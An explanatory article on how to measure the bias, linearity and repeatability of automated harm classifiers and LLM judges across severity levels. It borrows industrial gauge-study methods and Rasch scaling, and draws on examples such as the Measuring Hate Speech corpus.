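# Measuring the accuracy of automated harm classifiers across the severity range when labels are disputed

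## What harm classifiers report and why one accuracy figure misleads

A harm classifier is an automated system that scores or labels text for toxicity, harmfulness or refusal. Publishers run them on reader comments. AI developers run them on training data, users' requests to chatbots, and a new model's answers before release. Researchers measuring how often a model produces harmful text seldom read every answer. They count the answers the classifier labels harmful, so its errors affect the published rate.

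Evaluators usually cite a single accuracy figure, such as 90%, as evidence that a harm classifier works. That figure combines results for items of very different severity, meaning their position on a scale from harmless to extreme. A rude remark about a haircut and a plan to bomb a hospital each count as one item. Measuring instruments present a similar problem, since a caliper can be accurate on small parts but not on large ones. Manufacturers check for this with a linearity and bias study, in which they measure parts of known size at several points along the instrument's range and compare the readings with the known sizes. Evaluators can use the same procedure for harm classifiers if somebody can supply texts of known severity.

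### Toxicity scorers, safety classifiers and refusal detectors

Toxicity scorers take a short text and return a number. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service scores toxicity from 0 to 1 and also scores attributes such as insult, threat, identity attack and "severe toxicity". It will run only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. But Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it uses the same idea of toxicity.

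*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that a toxicity score reflects the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, assuming that half of all comments are. The paper warns against reading the score as a measure of severity or of the share of annotators who would agree. A crude "you idiot" could therefore score higher than a politely worded threat because the insult is easier to recognize. Inferring severity from the score requires experiments to establish how the two are related.

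A classifier's operating range is the span of severity in the content it scores in use. For a toxicity scorer applied to comments on news articles, this runs from friendly remarks through rudeness to threats, and on most sites the rude comments will far outnumber the threats.

Safety classifiers take as input either a user's prompt to a language model or the prompt together with the model's answer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reproduces a typical instruction in its appendix. The classifier receives a list of unsafe categories and the conversation, and must assess only the last message, writing "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any violated categories on the second. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for both prompts and answers (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

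Other safety classifiers return more than a label. The service in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide gives a yes/no flag and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. Microsoft's Foundry guardrails grade text as safe, low, medium or high in each of four harm categories, with a written description and an example for every level. In the violence category, "You are the bomb!" is safe, the claim that physical punishment does children no harm is low, and a plan to blow up a hospital is high. Advice on how to shoot a stranger without getting caught is medium, though many people would rate it high.

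An LLM judge is a general language model that does the same job by following a rubric in its prompt. The rubric specifies whether it outputs a verdict, a probability or a level.

The severity of the content a safety classifier handles depends heavily on where it is deployed. On a public chatbot, most inputs are homework questions and recipes, some are borderline, and very few are requests for attack plans. In a red-team exercise, where testers try to provoke a model into dangerous answers, most inputs may be requests for attack plans.

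Refusal detectors instead judge whether the model did what the user asked. They need both the prompt and the answer, and they usually return yes or no. Refusal detection is often one output of a larger system. *SalamahBench* (2026) explains that Qwen3Guard attaches a refusal label only to answers. *TRACE* (2026) describes another such system, PolyGuard from Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2, which gives separate verdicts on whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

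A refusal detector's operating range runs from full refusal, through partial refusal, to full compliance. An answer that declines to give a recipe for a poison but explains in general terms how the poison works is a partial refusal. The range describes compliance, which is different from harm. A model that explains how to boil an egg complies fully without causing harm, and OpenAI cautions that a refusal can trigger a harm flag if it discusses harmful content. A detector that is accurate on clear refusals and clear compliance may still be poor on partial cases, and its accuracy there has to be checked against reference values for compliance, not harm.

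### The arithmetic of pooled accuracy

Four rates describe a yes/no classifier. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share that it misses, so the two add up to 100%. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it lets through, and the false positive rate is the share that it flags by mistake, so these two also add up to 100%. Accuracy is the share of all items, harmful and harmless, that it classifies correctly.

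A classifier's sensitivity depends partly on which harmful items are in the test set. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of severe items and 60% of mild ones. If it is given two batches of 1,000 harmful items, its sensitivity will be higher on the batch with more severe items.

| Batch | Severe items caught | Mild items caught | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, 80% severe | 760 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 88% |
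| Live traffic, 10% severe | 95 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 63.5% |

The classifier is the same in both rows. Its developer would report in good faith that it misses 12% of harmful content, but the people who deploy it would find that it misses more than a third. A test set that leans toward the severe end is realistic. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that much of the existing research on AI safety concentrates on obviously harmful content such as violence and hate speech.

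The mix of severe and mild items can also change which classifier scores higher. Suppose a rival classifier catches 85% of severe items and 80% of mild ones. It scores 84% on the test set, below the first classifier's 88%, but 80.5% on the live traffic, 17 points above the first. A buyer who relied on the test set would pick the wrong product for that traffic, although a buyer who cared only about severe harm would have picked correctly. Neither buyer could tell from the pooled figures whether the choice was right.

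Adding harmless items makes matters worse. Let the first classifier have a specificity of 98%. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, with the harmful half 80% severe, its accuracy is 93%. In live traffic of which 1% is harmful, its accuracy rises to 97.7%, even though its sensitivity has dropped from 88% to 63.5%. (A program that never flagged anything would score 99% on the same traffic.)

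Specificity also depends on the mix of content in the test set. Microsoft's "safe" level covers history, medicine and official statistics as well as small talk. A classifier could pass practically every cake recipe and still flag one history lesson in five, so its specificity would depend on how many history lessons the tester included. The remedy in every case is to report error rates separately for each severity level and to subdivide the harmless content too.

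### The vocabulary of measurement

Industrial metrology has settled terms for the ways an instrument can go wrong. The definitions that follow come from the *Standard Guide for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* (2017), also known as E2782. The standards organization ASTM wrote the guide for the physical properties of manufactured objects, so applying it to text is an analogy. The analogy is easiest to follow with one instrument in mind, an LLM judge that scores text for hatefulness from 0 to 7.

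An accepted reference value is an agreed value used for comparison. Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety* uses a scale of this length and places a statement that all members of some identity group are ugly at level 4. If the evaluators adopt that level, the statement's reference value is 4.

Bias is the average of repeated measurements minus the reference value. If the judge scores the insult five times and returns 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3, the average is 3.2 and the bias is 3.2 − 4 = −0.8. Bias in this sense does not mean prejudice, and a classifier that treats every group alike can still have a large bias.

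Linearity is the change in bias over the operating range. A judge that scores every item 0.8 too low has a constant bias, so it counts as linear, and adding 0.8 to its scores corrects them. A judge with no bias on mild stereotypes and a bias of −2 on calls for genocide is not linear, and its errors are largest where they matter most. ASTM notes that people also use "linearity" to mean a straight-line relation between reading and true value. A judge can meet this second definition and fail the first. If its score rises by only 0.8 for each full step of severity, the relation is a straight line, but the bias grows with severity.

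Repeatability is the scatter in one operator's measurements of one object, taken under the same conditions within a short time. In the example, it is the spread among 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3. Reproducibility is the variation between the averages that different operators get when they measure the same objects with identical instruments. Two teams might run the same judge with the same rubric on the same hundred comments and get averages of 3.2 and 3.9, perhaps because only one of them pasted in the surrounding conversation. ASTM also allows a broader sense of reproducibility that covers several instruments, which would include disagreement between different judge models.

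A judge is stable if its bias does not change over time. If the insult averages 3.2 in March and 2.5 in September, the judge is unstable, and a fall in the measured rate of hate speech over the same months may reflect the change in the judge rather than a change in the content. Hosted classifiers are especially prone to this problem. OpenAI states that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without changelogs or fixed versions, so users could not keep the classifier constant between measurements.

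Resolution is the ability to tell differing objects apart. Microsoft describes a text model that can report all eight levels from 0 to 7, or on request only 0, 2, 4 and 6. On the four-level scale, the insult at level 4 and a dehumanizing text at level 5 are both reported as 4. ASTM's rule of thumb is about ten graduations across the natural spread of the objects. A four-level rubric falls well short of that, and a yes/no verdict has only two levels.

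Coarse resolution can also look like good repeatability. If a classifier's internal confidence varies between 0.6 and 0.9 when it scores the same item repeatedly, a cutoff of 0.5 will make it return "unsafe" every time. The variation will show up in the results only when an item's confidence lies near the cutoff. For yes/no instruments, the guide has a separate tool, the gage performance curve, which plots the probability that the gauge accepts an object against the object's real value. The equivalent for harm is the detection curve, which plots the probability of a flag against the item's severity.

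### Nobody holds a text of known severity

All of these properties except repeatability, reproducibility and resolution depend on the reference value, which is harder to establish for harm than for length, where a machinist can buy a certified steel block. ASTM lists three origins for an accepted reference value: scientific theory, experimental work by a national or international organization, and a consensus from collaborative work under a scientific or engineering group. No theory yields the severity of a threat, and no laboratory maintains a reference standard for insults, so only consensus remains. But people disagree about harm for reasons that more effort does not remove.

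Another possible source of consensus is a panel of classifiers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave six LLM judges the same answers from a chatbot, with no correct labels to compare against. They measured how far the judges agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. One set of 300 answers covered advice in regulated fields such as finance and automated decisions such as hiring. A second set of 56 covered violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics.

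Alpha for whether an English answer was safe was 0.60 on the violent topics and −0.04 on advice and decisions. On advice and decisions, the judges still gave matching verdicts about 74% of the time, but most of them called nearly everything safe, so frequent matches would be expected by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the same answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. Its disagreement looks more like a different definition of harm than random error.

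The contrast probably overstates the gap somewhat. The chatbot had mostly refused the violent requests, which made those answers easy to judge, and alpha tends to fall when one label dominates. All six judges also date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may agree more. Even so, a panel like this one could not supply reference values for financial advice. It could supply a majority verdict for violence, but the study had no human labels to check that verdict against. Six judges who often made the same mistake could also produce an alpha of 0.60.

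## How a linearity and bias study works

A linearity and bias study assumes that the reference values are correct. That is a large assumption for harm, so the procedure is easier to follow if we start with steel parts, where careful inspection can supply the reference values.

### From parts to a fitted line

The usual version comes from *Measurement Systems Analysis* (Down, Czubak and colleagues, 2010), a manual for suppliers to Chrysler, Ford and General Motors. It uses at least five parts whose sizes cover the instrument's operating range. Inspectors first measure each part in detail to establish its reference value. Then one of the instrument's regular operators measures each part at least ten times, in random order, which makes it harder to remember an earlier reading and repeat it.

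Let xᵢ be the reference value of part i and yᵢⱼ the j-th reading of that part. The bias of a single reading is

bᵢⱼ = yᵢⱼ − xᵢ

and the average over a part's m readings is the bias at that point of the range. With g parts there are gm readings in all. The analyst plots every bias against its reference value and fits the straight line b = c + a·x by least squares:

a = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(bᵢⱼ − b̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

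c = b̄ − a·x̄

The sums run over all the readings, and x̄ and b̄ are the averages of the reference values and the biases. The slope a is the change in bias per unit of size. The intercept c is the predicted bias for a part of size zero.

Two t tests follow. A t statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, which is the amount by which chance alone would typically move the estimate from one study to the next. The standard errors depend on s, the typical distance of the readings from the line:

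s = √[ Σ(bᵢⱼ − c − a·xᵢ)² / (gm − 2) ]

t for the slope = a / [ s / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ]

t for the intercept = c / [ s · √( 1/(gm) + x̄² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ) ]

The analyst compares the t statistics for the slope and intercept with the t distribution on gm − 2 degrees of freedom. A slope clearly different from zero means that the bias changes with size. The intercept then matters much less, because the study may not include any parts near size zero. If the slope is zero, the bias is the same at every size, and the intercept test shows whether it differs from zero.

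### Five parts, twelve readings each

Down and colleagues work through an example that software companies now use in their documentation. The lead operator measured five parts, with reference values of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, twelve times each. The standard errors and p-values below come from SPC for Excel's *Gage Linearity Bias Study*, which reanalyzes the same 60 readings.

| Reference value | Average bias | Standard error | p |
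|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.492 | 0.036 | <0.001 |
| 4 | +0.125 | 0.129 | 0.354 |
| 6 | +0.025 | 0.057 | 0.667 |
| 8 | −0.292 | 0.029 | <0.001 |
| 10 | −0.617 | 0.042 | <0.001 |

The average of all 60 biases is −0.053. JMP's *Example of the Bias Report and Linearity Study* (2025) gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.115 to 0.009, which includes zero, so the average bias is not significantly different from zero. An engineer who checked only the average would approve the instrument, even though it reads the smallest part half a unit too large and the largest part more than half a unit too small.

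The fitted line is b = 0.737 − 0.132x. The slope is significant because its t statistic, −12.04, is beyond the threshold of ±2.00. Minitab's *Example of Gage Linearity and Bias Study*, which uses the same design, explains that when the slope is significant, the engineer has to use the individual biases instead of the overall average.

None of these summaries shows that the readings for the part of size 4 fall into two clusters. Ten lie between 3.8 and 4.2, and the other two are 5.0 and 5.1. Without those two, the part's bias would be −0.06 instead of +0.125. Down and colleagues notice the clusters and suspect a special cause. They also suggest that a straight line may not suit the data, because the line explains only 71% of the variation in bias (its R²). This inference looks weak, because scattered readings lower R² just as a curved relation does. All five averages lie within 0.09 of the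 line, and about two thirds of the scatter around it comes from the part of size 4 alone.

### A judge that scores from 0 to 4

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a hypothetical LLM judge scores text from 0 (harmless) to 4 (extreme). It has scored the same number of items at each reference level.

| Reference level | Mean score | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 1.3 | +0.3 |
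| 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 3.4 | −0.6 |

The five biases add up to zero, so the mean bias is zero. The slope calculation multiplies each bias by the signed distance of its level from level 2, the middle level. The products add up to −3.0 and the squared distances add up to 10, so the slope is −3.0 / 10 = −0.3. The judge overrates harmless text and underrates extreme text, and its score rises by only 0.7 for each level of severity.

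The mean bias is zero only because every level has the same number of items. On a public chatbot where 70% of items are at level 0, 20% at level 1 and 10% at level 2, the true average severity is 0.40, but the judge's average would be 0.88. In a red-team exercise with 70% at level 4, 20% at level 3 and 10% at level 2, the true average is 3.60 and the judge's would be 3.12. A developer comparing the two settings would measure a gap of 2.24 levels, when the true gap is 3.20.

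The ends of the scale can produce part of a slope like this. Suppose a second judge gives the right score 80% of the time and otherwise misses by one level, up and down equally often. Its bias at levels 1, 2 and 3 is zero. But it cannot score below 0 or above 4, so at level 0 every miss goes up and at level 4 every miss goes down. If it still misses 20% of the time there, the biases at the two ends are +0.2 and −0.2, and the fitted slope is −0.08. Averaging more runs of the judge would not remove this slope, but taking the most frequent score for each item would.

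Fitting the line also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is the same size as the step from 3 to 4, which is true of millimeters but needs to be justified for levels of harm.

### Constant bias and straight lines

ASTM sets up the same regression slightly differently, with the readings themselves on the vertical axis:

y = m·x + B

A perfect instrument has m = 1 and B = 0. Since bias is y − x, the two slopes are related by m = 1 + a. The car-industry gauge has m = 0.868 and the first hypothetical judge has m = 0.7.

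When the scores are on the vertical axis, the relevant hypothesis is m = 1. Most regression software tests by default whether the slope is zero, but that test only shows whether the judge responds to severity at all, and almost any judge will pass it. Correlation is no better as a check, because the first judge's mean scores correlate perfectly with the reference levels even though it is wrong at four of the five.

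ASTM's two senses of linearity require different tests of this line. To show constant bias, the analyst has to show that m = 1, whereas to show a straight-line relation, the analyst has to show that no curve fits better, whatever the value of m. The first judge passes only the second test. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Gage Linearity* uses "linearity is present" for a significant slope, which means the instrument's bias is not constant. Because the term is used in such different ways, it is better for a published classifier study to report the slope and the bias at each level than to call the classifier linear.

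A slope of zero does not guarantee constant bias either. A third judge, also constructed, has mean scores of 0.2, 0.6, 2.0, 3.4 and 3.8, so its biases are +0.2, −0.4, 0, +0.4 and −0.2. The mean bias and the slope are both zero, yet the judge underrates mildly harmful items and overrates serious ones. A judge that tends to give scores near the ends of the scale could easily behave this way. A straight line cannot detect this pattern however large the sample, and here even a quadratic curve comes out flat. It is safer to estimate a separate mean bias for each level and check whether those five means fit the data better than the line does.

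### More items, not more reruns

The industrial study can use one part per size because a caliper measures two steel parts of the same size in much the same way. A classifier can score two equally severe insults very differently. For example, it may consistently overrate an insult that contains a slur it recognizes and underrate one phrased as an ironic compliment. Running the classifier twelve times on the first insult would show how much its score varies between runs, but not how it handles the second.

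LLM judges' scores can vary widely from run to run. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges scored answers to 29 questions in 50 repeated trials. Differences between repeated scores for the same question made up 44.7% of the variance, and differences between questions made up the other 55.3%. Consistent errors can contribute to that 55.3%, because a judge that misreads one answer the same way 50 times also adds to the variance between questions. Reruns can't separate these errors from genuine differences in answer quality, so the paper goes too far in attributing the whole 55.3% to quality.

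Down and colleagues want analysts to check repeatability before interpreting bias. They divide the standard deviation of repeated readings by the standard deviation expected across the parts, and their general guideline for measurement error treats anything over 30% as unacceptable. These judges' 44.7% share of the variance is about 67% of the standard deviation, so they would fail badly. But the guideline covers differences between operators as well as repeatability, and the manual warns against using it as the only criterion. The percentage would also be lower on texts ranging from harmless to extreme, because the items would differ more from one another.

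Good repeatability does not rule out bias. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score 200 instances per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, so another rerun on the same instances would give nearly the same averages. But a judge that scored every instance far too high could produce intervals just as narrow. A classifier such as Detoxify returns the same score whenever it receives the same text, so its repeated scores for a single item have no scatter. A study that estimated its standard error from reruns would get zero, and any bias, however small, would count as statistically significant.

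*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) explicitly applies the car-industry manual to LLM judges, but uses only its treatment of repeatability and reproducibility. The paper's model splits the variation in a panel's verdicts among the items, the judges and deliberate changes in conditions, such as a stricter rubric or a swapped order of answers. It includes a term for how strongly each judge responds to an item, which resembles the slope m but uses the panel's own consensus instead of a reference value. The model can therefore detect a judge that compresses the scale more than the others do, but it can't detect compression that all the judges share equally.

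The model is meant to find the majority verdicts that a human should review. In the half of the verdicts that it rates safest to accept, an average of 14.7% are wrong across five benchmarks, compared with 17.4% for the best rival method. The benchmarks cover preferences, hallucination, multiple-choice questions and instruction following, but not harm. An evaluator could use the method to find doubtful items in a harm study, but would still have to estimate bias and linearity against reference values.

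### Items nested within levels

A study of text needs many different items at each level, and possibly several runs of each item. Statisticians call such items nested, since each belongs to one level only. The model for the bias of item j at level i on run k gains a term:

bᵢⱼₖ = c + a·xᵢ + uᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

Here uᵢⱼ is the error that stays with the item on every run, like the classifier's habitual misreading of the ironic compliment, and eᵢⱼₖ is the error that changes from run to run. If their standard deviations are τ and σ, and each level has n items with r runs each, the standard error of the mean bias at a level is

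√( τ²/n + σ²/(nr) )

Adding runs shrinks only the second term, while adding items shrinks both. Suppose τ is 0.8 and σ is 0.3 (constructed values again), and the evaluators can collect at most 60 scores per level.

| Items at the level | Runs per item | Standard error of the mean bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.23 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.11 |

The budget for estimating bias is better spent on new items than on reruns. A few reruns of some items are still worthwhile, because τ and σ can't be distinguished without them.

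The analysis has to match the design. An ordinary regression on 12 texts with five runs each treats the 60 scores as independent, which gives a standard error of about 0.11 when the correct value is 0.23. The industrial formula underestimates it further. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Gage Bias* says that when several parts share a reference value, the program pools only the spread of readings within each part. Applied to the 12 texts, this would give about 0.04, roughly a sixth of the correct value. The formula is reasonable for steel parts, but Down and colleagues limit their procedures to cases where variation within each part is negligible and operators do not react differently to particular parts. A classifier that reacts to particular wordings does not meet the second condition.

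One standard remedy is a mixed model, which estimates τ and σ separately and calculates the standard errors from both. The other is clustered standard errors, which keep the ordinary fitted line but treat all the scores of one item as a single group when calculating the line's uncertainty. If every item has the same number of runs, the analyst can also average each item's runs and fit the line to those averages, which gives the same slope.

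Test sets often contain dozens of prompts built from one template, with only the name of the weapon or the target changed. The analyst should cluster these prompts by template rather than by item, because a classifier that misjudges one will probably misjudge most of the rest. Forty such prompts therefore provide much less information than forty unrelated ones.

### Testing for equivalence

Even in a sound analysis, a slope that is not significant does not show that the classifier is linear, because the study may have been too small to detect a slope. ASTM likewise warns that failing to detect a bias does not mean that the bias is zero. Down and colleagues add that a measurement system with poor repeatability can have a bias that is "statistically zero" but still larger than its users can accept.

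One graphical rule accepts an instrument's linearity if the line of zero bias lies entirely within the confidence band around the fitted line. The band widens when readings are fewer or more scattered, so an instrument passes more easily when the study is worse.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The evaluators first fix a tolerance, the largest slope they could live with. The starting hypothesis is that the true slope lies outside the tolerance, and they may call the classifier linear enough only if the data rule that out. In practice they compute a 90% confidence interval for the slope and check that all of it lies inside the tolerance. (The interval is 90% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at 5% each, one against a slope that is too negative and one against a slope that is too positive.)

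If the evaluators accept a change in bias of at most 0.4 between level 0 and level 4, the slope over those four steps must be between −0.1 and +0.1. The two constructed studies below have the same scatter as before and one run per item.

| Items per level | Fitted slope | Standard error | Ordinary test of zero slope | 90% interval | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.12 | 0.078 | Not significant (p = 0.13) | −0.25 to +0.01 | Fails |
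| 300 | −0.04 | 0.016 | Significant (p = 0.01) | −0.07 to −0.01 | Passes |

The ordinary test gives the wrong result for both classifiers. The first passes, although its bias could plausibly change by a full level across the range, and the second fails, although its bias almost certainly changes by less than a third of a level.

The third judge, whose errors are S-shaped, would still pass a tolerance on the slope. To catch it, evaluators can set a tolerance for the bias at each level and require every level to pass. If the bias is within ±0.25 at all five levels, the biases at any two levels can differ by at most 0.5, so the requirement limits bias and non-linearity together. Because every level must pass, no correction for multiple tests is needed. This approach requires a larger sample. With the scatter assumed here, a judge with no bias would need nearly 160 different items per level,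 or about 800 in total, to have an 80% chance of passing.

The tolerance has to come from how the scores will be used. Down and colleagues refer to a "maximum permissible error" set by the instrument's calibration procedure, but evaluators of a harm classifier will usually have to set their own tolerance. If a developer treats a half-level difference between two models as grounds for delaying a release, the tolerance should be well below half a level, because a change in bias of that size across the range could produce the difference by itself. The evaluators should also record the tolerance before they score anything, because after seeing an interval that ends at −0.13, they could easily decide that 0.15 was acceptable all along.

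An instrument that fails the test can still be useful. Down and colleagues recommend recalibrating it first. If recalibration cannot bring the bias to zero throughout the range, they still allow the instrument to be used for controlling a production process, though not for analysis, as long as it remains stable. Similarly, a developer could use a judge with a known slope to watch for a sudden rise in harmful answers from one week to the next, without publishing its average score as a measure of how severe those answers are.

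## Building a severity scale and placing raters on it

The slope in a linearity study has a clear meaning only if a step of severity is the same size everywhere on the scale. Statisticians call such a scale an interval scale. Temperature is the usual example, because the difference between 10 and 15 degrees equals the difference between 25 and 30. A harm rubric with levels from 0 to 4 guarantees only that each level is worse than the one below it.

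The spacing between levels can determine whether a judge counts as linear. Suppose a judge rates 30% of the items at each of levels 1 to 4 one level too low and gets the rest right. Its bias is −0.3 at all four levels, and the slope is zero. Now suppose the step from level 3 to level 4 is really three times as large as the others, so the levels belong at 1, 2, 3 and 6. The judge makes the same mistakes, but each one at the top level is now an error of three units, so the bias there becomes −0.9 and the fitted slope −0.13. Changing the unit of the whole scale, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, would not cause this problem, because the biases and the gaps between reference values would change by the same factor.

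### Written levels and comparisons

The easiest way to build a scale is to describe each level in words and ask raters to pick one. Microsoft's four severity levels work this way, as do those of BingoGuard, another safety classifier.

The wording of the levels can mix severity with certainty. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), annotators choose among "not harmful", "likely not harmful", "ambiguous", "likely harmful" and "clearly harmful". These labels mostly describe how sure the annotator is. An annotator might label a coded call for violence "likely harmful" and a plain insult "clearly harmful", even though the call for violence is more severe. The labels suit that study, which uses deliberately ambiguous posts, but they would make a poor horizontal axis for a linearity plot.

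Careful wording does not make the steps equal either. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020), Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues defined eight levels of speech about social groups, from counterspeech and support up to calls for genocide, and picked ten comments to illustrate each. They then measured comments on a separate scale, built with the Rasch model explained below. The table shows one of their examples for each level from neutral upward.

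| Written level | Score of the example | Step from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Neutral | −0.50 | |
| 1. Prejudice | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 2. Hostility | 1.18 | 0.28 |
| 3. Dehumanization | 1.51 | 0.33 |
| 4. Violence | 2.55 | 1.04 |
| 5. Genocide | 2.69 | 0.14 |

Single examples make the irregularity look larger than it is. But the averages for each level also put hostility close to dehumanization and violence close to genocide, and the team considered merging each pair.

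Raters can also compare texts instead of grading them. They see two comments and say which is worse, and the Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into positions on a scale. If θᵢ and θⱼ are the severities of comments i and j, the probability that a rater finds i worse is

P(i worse than j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

which is the same as

log[ P / (1 − P) ] = θᵢ − θⱼ

The scale uses the natural logarithm of the odds, so its unit is the logit. A difference of one logit between two items means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a rater will find the higher one worse. If 73% of raters find A worse than B, A is one logit above B. If 88% find B worse than C, B is two logits above C. The model then predicts that A is three logits above C and that 95% of raters would find A worse than C. Evaluators can check this by asking raters to compare A and C directly. If such predictions hold along the whole scale,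 the unit is consistent.

Comparing comments in pairs removes the effect of raters' different thresholds, since a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree that comment A is worse than comment B. But it also means the scale has no point marking where harm begins, because raters never judge whether either comment is harmful at all. Extreme pairs alone can't be used to measure distances on the scale. Every rater will find a bomb plot worse than a rude remark, and a probability of 100% corresponds to an infinite distance. Evaluators therefore need a chain of intermediate comments that raters sometimes rank differently.

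Comparing every pair in a set of a thousand comments would take 499,500 comparisons. Best-worst scaling requires fewer judgments because raters see a small group of comments, typically four, and pick the most and least extreme. In a group of four, those two answers determine the order of five of the six pairs. *Ruddit* (2021) used this method to score the offensiveness of Reddit comments. Its split-half reliability, the correlation between scores calculated from two halves of the ratings, was about 0.88. The scores are therefore quite reproducible, but this does not mean that equal differences in score represent equal differences in offensiveness. A common scoring rule subtracts the share of times a comment was picked as least offensive from the share of times it was picked as most offensive. This score cannot go beyond −1 or +1, so it compresses the differences between comments at both ends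 of the scale.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The Rasch model produces a logit scale from ordinary ratings. It was originally a model of examinations, in which a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends on the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. In the late 1980s the psychometrician John Linacre added a term for the judge, which made the model suitable for essays and other work that people grade. For ratings of harm, the text takes the place of the pupil:

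log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

The left side compares two neighboring answers on a rating scale, such as "agree" and "neutral". pₖ is the probability that rater j chooses answer k to question i about comment n, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next lower answer.

θₙ is the severity of the comment. δᵢ is the difficulty of the question, meaning how severe a comment must be before raters tend to answer yes. "Does this call for genocide?" is more difficult in this sense than "Is this disrespectful?" αⱼ is the rater threshold, which is high for someone who needs to see a lot of harm before giving a higher rating. (The Rasch literature calls αⱼ the rater's "severity", which is easy to confuse with the severity of the comment.) τₖ is the step difficulty, the extra difficulty of moving up from answer k−1 to answer k.

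Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, read a comment with a severity of 1.5. They then say whether it humiliates a group, choosing "disagree" (0), "neutral" (1) or "agree" (2). The question's difficulty is 0.6, and the step difficulties are −0.8 for reaching "neutral" and +0.8 for reaching "agree". Ana's threshold is −0.5 and Ben's is +0.5. These numbers are invented.

For Ana, the log-odds of "neutral" against "disagree" are 1.5 − 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.2, and the log-odds of "agree" against "neutral" are 1.5 − 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.6. Ben's threshold is one logit higher, so his log-odds are 1.2 and −0.4. Each rater's three probabilities must add up to 100%, so the two log-odds determine all three.

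| Rater | Threshold | Disagree | Neutral | Agree | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.5 | 4% | 34% | 62% | 1.58 |
| Ben | +0.5 | 15% | 51% | 34% | 1.19 |

Ana will most likely agree and Ben will most likely choose "neutral", although the comment is equally severe in both rows. A majority vote would treat their answers as a dispute about the comment. The Rasch model attributes the difference to their thresholds, provided that Ben also rates other comments lower than Ana does.

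Software estimates all the terms together by searching for the values that make the observed ratings most likely. This works only if the raters overlap in the comments they rate. Suppose Ana and a colleague rate one batch of comments, Ben and another colleague rate a second batch, and the batches have no comments or raters in common. Adding 1 to the severity of every comment in Ben's batch and 1 to the thresholds of both its raters would leave every predicted rating unchanged, so nobody could tell from the ratings whether Ben's batch contained worse comments or its raters had higher thresholds.

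When raters label overlapping sets of items, agreement between them matters less than it does in most labeling projects. Kennedy and colleagues want each rater to be consistent, so that a single threshold describes that rater well. They also point out that raters can agree closely because they share a bias.

An evaluator can add a harm classifier to the same model as another rater. If the classifier answers the same questions as the human raters, the model estimates its threshold in logits, the units of the severity scale. A threshold 0.5 logits below that of the reference raters is a bias of +0.5 logits. Subtracting a reference value in logits directly from a classifier's 0 to 4 scores would be meaningless because those scores are not in logits.

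### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Kennedy and colleagues applied the model to a large collection of online comments. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting dataset of 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, labeled by 11,143 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

Less than 1% of online comments contain hate speech, so a random sample would have left most of the scale empty. The team used one model to find comments that mention a social group and another to estimate how hateful they are. It then oversampled the relevant comments at both ends of the estimated range. In a pilot round, the team used Perspective API's identity attack score as the estimate of hatefulness, so the choice of early comments depended partly on an existing harm classifier.

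Each annotator received 20 new comments and six from the reference set, the examples the team had picked for its written levels. Four annotators saw each new comment, while each reference comment received 500 to 1,200 ratings. The overlap connected all the annotators in a single network, without which the model could not separate the annotators' thresholds from the comments' severities.

The ten questions covered sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, inferior status, dehumanization, violence, genocide, whether the comment attacks or defends the group, and whether it is hate speech. The possible answers to the hate speech question were yes, no and unclear, and the other questions had five possible answers each. The estimated difficulties ranged from −2.62 for sentiment to 3.11 for genocide, with insult at −0.94, hate speech at 0.86 and violence at 2.22. The team expected this order.

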